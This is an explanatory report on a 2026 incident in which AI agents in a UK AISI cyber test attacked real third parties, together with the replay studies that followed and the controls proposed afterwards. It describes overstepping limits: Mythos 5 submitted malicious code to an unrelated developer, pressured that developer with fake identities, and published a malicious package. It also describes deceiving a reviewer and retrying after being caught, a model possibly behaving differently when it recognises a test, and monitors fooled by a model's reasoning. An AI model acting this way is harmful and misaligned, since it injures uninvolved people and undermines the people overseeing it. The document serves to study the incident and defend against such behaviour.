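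AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and do what a capable human attacker could. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, but there was no comparable barrier between them and the outside world. The instructions listed some systems as out of scope but did not tell the agents to stay off the internet or avoid social engineering, because AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

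In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that its target got software from GitHub and searched there for a related project. It chose one belonging to a developer who had nothing to do with the test, submitted malicious code, and used fake identities to press the developer to accept it. When an outside reviewer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to correct it, and tried to add the code again. It continued until the run reached its length limit. The developer never accepted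 the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

An agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI had meant to run separate tests, but the open internet let the agents affect one another's results.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had gone undetected since July 25 because AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself.

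The missing instructions explain only part of this. Some challenges mistakenly prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that in seven of ten such runs, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network. Ten runs are too few to estimate a precise rate, and the agent had no permitted way to finish the task. But a human tester in that position would normally tell the client that the scope made the test impossible. AISI adds that some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

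### Would a clearer instruction have helped?

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's full study of the incident. Because a long run produces more text than a model can handle at once, software periodically condenses the work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the agent was on the real internet.

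The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access produced the results of its actions. Separately, the researchers asked it direct questions, such as whether the attack would harm a real person. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 for each model.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 trials.

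An explicit ban therefore worked far better than facts from which the agent could have inferred one. Instructions for an agent should state prohibitions outright, even if they seem obvious. But three failures in 25 is a high rate when each failure is an attack on a stranger. At that rate, a team that ran such an agent 20 times would expect two or three breaches, and with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. The ban might have worked better if it had been in the original prompt, where such instructions usually go, or if it had come before the agent started its attack.

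Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the developer was part of the simulation. Sometimes it argued that the developer could not be a third party, because a real exercise would never authorise an attack on one. Rarely, it noted that the developer was not on the list of excluded systems. The 2008 NIST template also has such a list, but human testers understand that it only removes items from an agreed list of targets. No exclusion list could name everyone on the internet, so an agent's instructions should list what it may attack and forbid everything else.

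Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning", because the invalid arguments they found all favoured carrying on. They suspect that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, since they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Other models respond better to rules about permission. In one of four separate incidents that Anthropic assessed from its own security evaluations, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was in scope, because the company was reachable and had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. When researchers replayed parts of the run and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

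### How newer models compared

AISI also built 100 simulated security challenges, each with an in-scope target. Every run began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. AISI then measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an unrelated third party.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
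| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters because a low rate doesn't always mean a model respected the scope. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mainly because it expected the attempt to be difficult, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs, before the run was due to end, it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

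Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September. XenoSpectrum says Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason for the improvement. Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often.

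In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. Its attacks still violated its instructions.

Passing one simulation is also a poor guide to how an agent will act in the next. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its own incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never began an attack in AISI's 100 challenges, but in its replay they frequently continued one already under way. The replay and the challenges differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a team that catches an agent out of scope should end the run rather than correct the agent and let it resume.

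### A live test at a university

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and seven AI agents test a university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. The scope was 12 subnets (blocks of network addresses). Six of the agents already existed. The researchers built the seventh, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among many smaller agents and checks their findings.

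ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid weaknesses, and 82% of its submissions were correct. It was good at searching the network systematically and could pursue several leads at once, but it raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces. One version cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional.

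The professionals seem to have worked under the penetration-test rules that Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed, which told them to ask before any risky action. The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved some flagged actions they would normally have interrupted. This made the test less realistic, because it couldn't show whether the staff would have caught a real intruder. But it meant the people responsible for the network were checking suspicious activity during the test.

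AISI's agents had no such supervisors, and the developer they targeted had no way of knowing about the test. The university study shows that an agent can find useful weaknesses in a live network within an agreed range of addresses and with the owner's staff watching. Its agents used older models, so it can't show that supervision would have restrained Mythos 5.

### Moving rules out of the prompt

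Most ordinary rules of engagement can be given to the agent as instructions in a prompt or built into the environment as limits on what it can do. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

| Subject | Rule in the prompt | Rule in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Attack only the listed machines | The network carries traffic only to listed addresses |
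| Outsiders | Do not contact anyone | The agent gets copies of outside websites and cannot post or send email |
| Risky actions | Ask first | Software holds the action until a person approves it |
| Stopping | Stop if you leave the scope | A monitor or a person can cut the connection at once |

The two forms have to agree. In all four of Anthropic's own incidents, the prompt stated that the agent had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. None of the prompts said which systems were in scope. The false statement gave the agents a reason to treat real websites as simulated. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the agent used login details from one of them to enter a security company's real database.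 Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

#### Permitted addresses

A list of permitted network addresses would have stopped the attack on the GitHub developer only if it excluded GitHub. Security testers have good reason to want access to GitHub, which hosts many of their tools. A filter that allows or blocks whole sites can't allow them to download a tool while blocking messages to its developer. It is safer for testers to copy the tools they expect to need into the test environment beforehand and add others on request.

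An agent without internet access may fail at an attack that a criminal with the same model could complete, so the test may understate the danger. The test also can't show whether the agent would have attacked a third party, unless the environment records the attempts it blocks. Those attempts belong in the final report even though they did no harm, because a client would want to know that an agent tried to leave the scope, say, 30 times.

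#### Human approval

A person can't approve every step the agent takes. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and an approver who sees hundreds of routine requests will soon stop reading them carefully. It makes more sense to require approval only for a few kinds of action, such as creating an account, sending a message, publishing anything or using a newly found password.

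An agent can also get past an approver by persisting. If an approver catches 95% of bad requests and the agent makes 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is a realistic worry because Mythos 5 tried again after a reviewer had exposed its code. A refusal should block that whole line of attack or end the run.

The approver should also look at what an action does before reading the agent's explanation of it. Anthropic tested monitoring software that reviews a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the incident with the malicious package because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Monitors that watch a run live and can block actions caught the behaviour reliably. A human approver could also be persuaded by an agent's reasoning, but a list of permitted addresses applies regardless of it.

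#### Stop switches

AISI could stop its runs quickly, but three days passed before anyone knew there was a reason to. A stop switch needs a trigger, such as a connection to an address not on the list. Cutting the connection also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and accounts or code it left on outside sites may still be there for another agent to find.

The agent also needs a way to stop. Human testers can phone their contact when something looks wrong. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. A command that ends the run and alerts a person is easy to give an agent, and reporting that a task has no permitted solution should count as an acceptable result.

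#### What AISI and Anthropic changed

AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, and staff must now justify it. In its August report, it also promised finer network controls, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each challenge can be solved within the rules. AISI had scanned about 40,000 of its old records for similar behaviour when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

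Anthropic has added live monitoring and strengthened its test environments. Outside partners must now meet security requirements before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic's pre-release tests include a challenge with no solution inside the permitted scope, the situation that had caught both organisations unprepared.

These changes rely mainly on the environment, which seems right. Clear instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the number of violations the model attempts and the other controls have to stop, and because a breach of a clear rule is much better evidence about a model than a breach of a vague one.

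### Who answers for a breach

The Record reported in August that the incidents have raised questions about liability and disclosure. An agent can't sign the rules of engagement or pay compensation, so responsibility has to fall on the people and organisations behind it. These may include the tester who started the run, the company that built the test environment, the model's provider and the client who ordered the work.

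Criminal law is hard to apply to these cases, because a tester whose agent strays outside the test did not intend to enter anyone else's system. That defence has been weaker since the summer of 2026, because anyone who now gives an agent unrestricted internet access with its safeguards off has had public warning of what might happen. A victim may do better with a civil claim that the tester was careless, though the outcome would depend on the country and on what harm the victim could prove.

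The organisation that runs the agent seems to be the first that should answer for what the agent does, because it chooses the agent's access and can end the run. AISI largely accepted this for its own test, acknowledging that its design had enabled the behaviour to some degree and that it had not revisited its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved.

Providers bear some responsibility too, because testers choose their precautions partly on the basis of what the provider discloses about the model. Anthropic had published reports of milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, but its pre-release checks had not revealed anything this severe. A provider that knows its model tends to go outside the scope of a test should have to tell anyone who tests it without safeguards.

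Heavy liability might discourage testers from running the tests that reveal such behaviour, or from admitting what went wrong. AISI published its report a week after discovering the incident, and other evaluators can learn from it. But if testers don't pay for the damage a breach causes, the cost will fall on strangers. A compromise would be to treat testers more leniently if they had enforced the scope technically, reported the breach promptly and paid for the clean-up.

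The helpdesk company can settle much of this in advance in its contract. If the red team it hires uses an agent, the rules of engagement should name a person responsible for each run, with the power to stop it. They should also state who will notify outsiders and who will pay for any damage. The liability clause that the Japanese guide suggests can divide the cost between the company and its testers, but it can't take away an outsider's right to sue either of them.

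### People who never agreed to the test

When testers deceive bank employees, the employer has agreed to the test and can look after them afterwards, but the GitHub developer had no such protection. Volunteers did some of the work that AISI's controls should have done. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, and a human reviewer refused to approve it. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

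Keeping agents away from outsiders is by far the best protection. If a test needs the open internet, the testers could route all traffic through a few fixed IP addresses registered to a named organisation with a staffed phone number, so that outsiders can identify and reach them. Testers of physical security carry a signed letter for the same reason. The test network would have to enforce this routing and block every other way out, because the agent in AISI's test used an anonymity network that hid where its traffic came from.

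Outsiders also need to hear about a breach quickly. AISI told GitHub what had happened before publishing its report. They worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had dealt with, and AISI contacted others who were affected. Anthropic also notified everyone affected by its own incidents, but it did not find one from January 2026 until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic found them only while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that is investigating the incidents, so it could not have told the people whose systems the agent had entered any sooner. An automatic log of every outside address an agent contacts would make such searches much faster and give testers a list of the people they need to notify.
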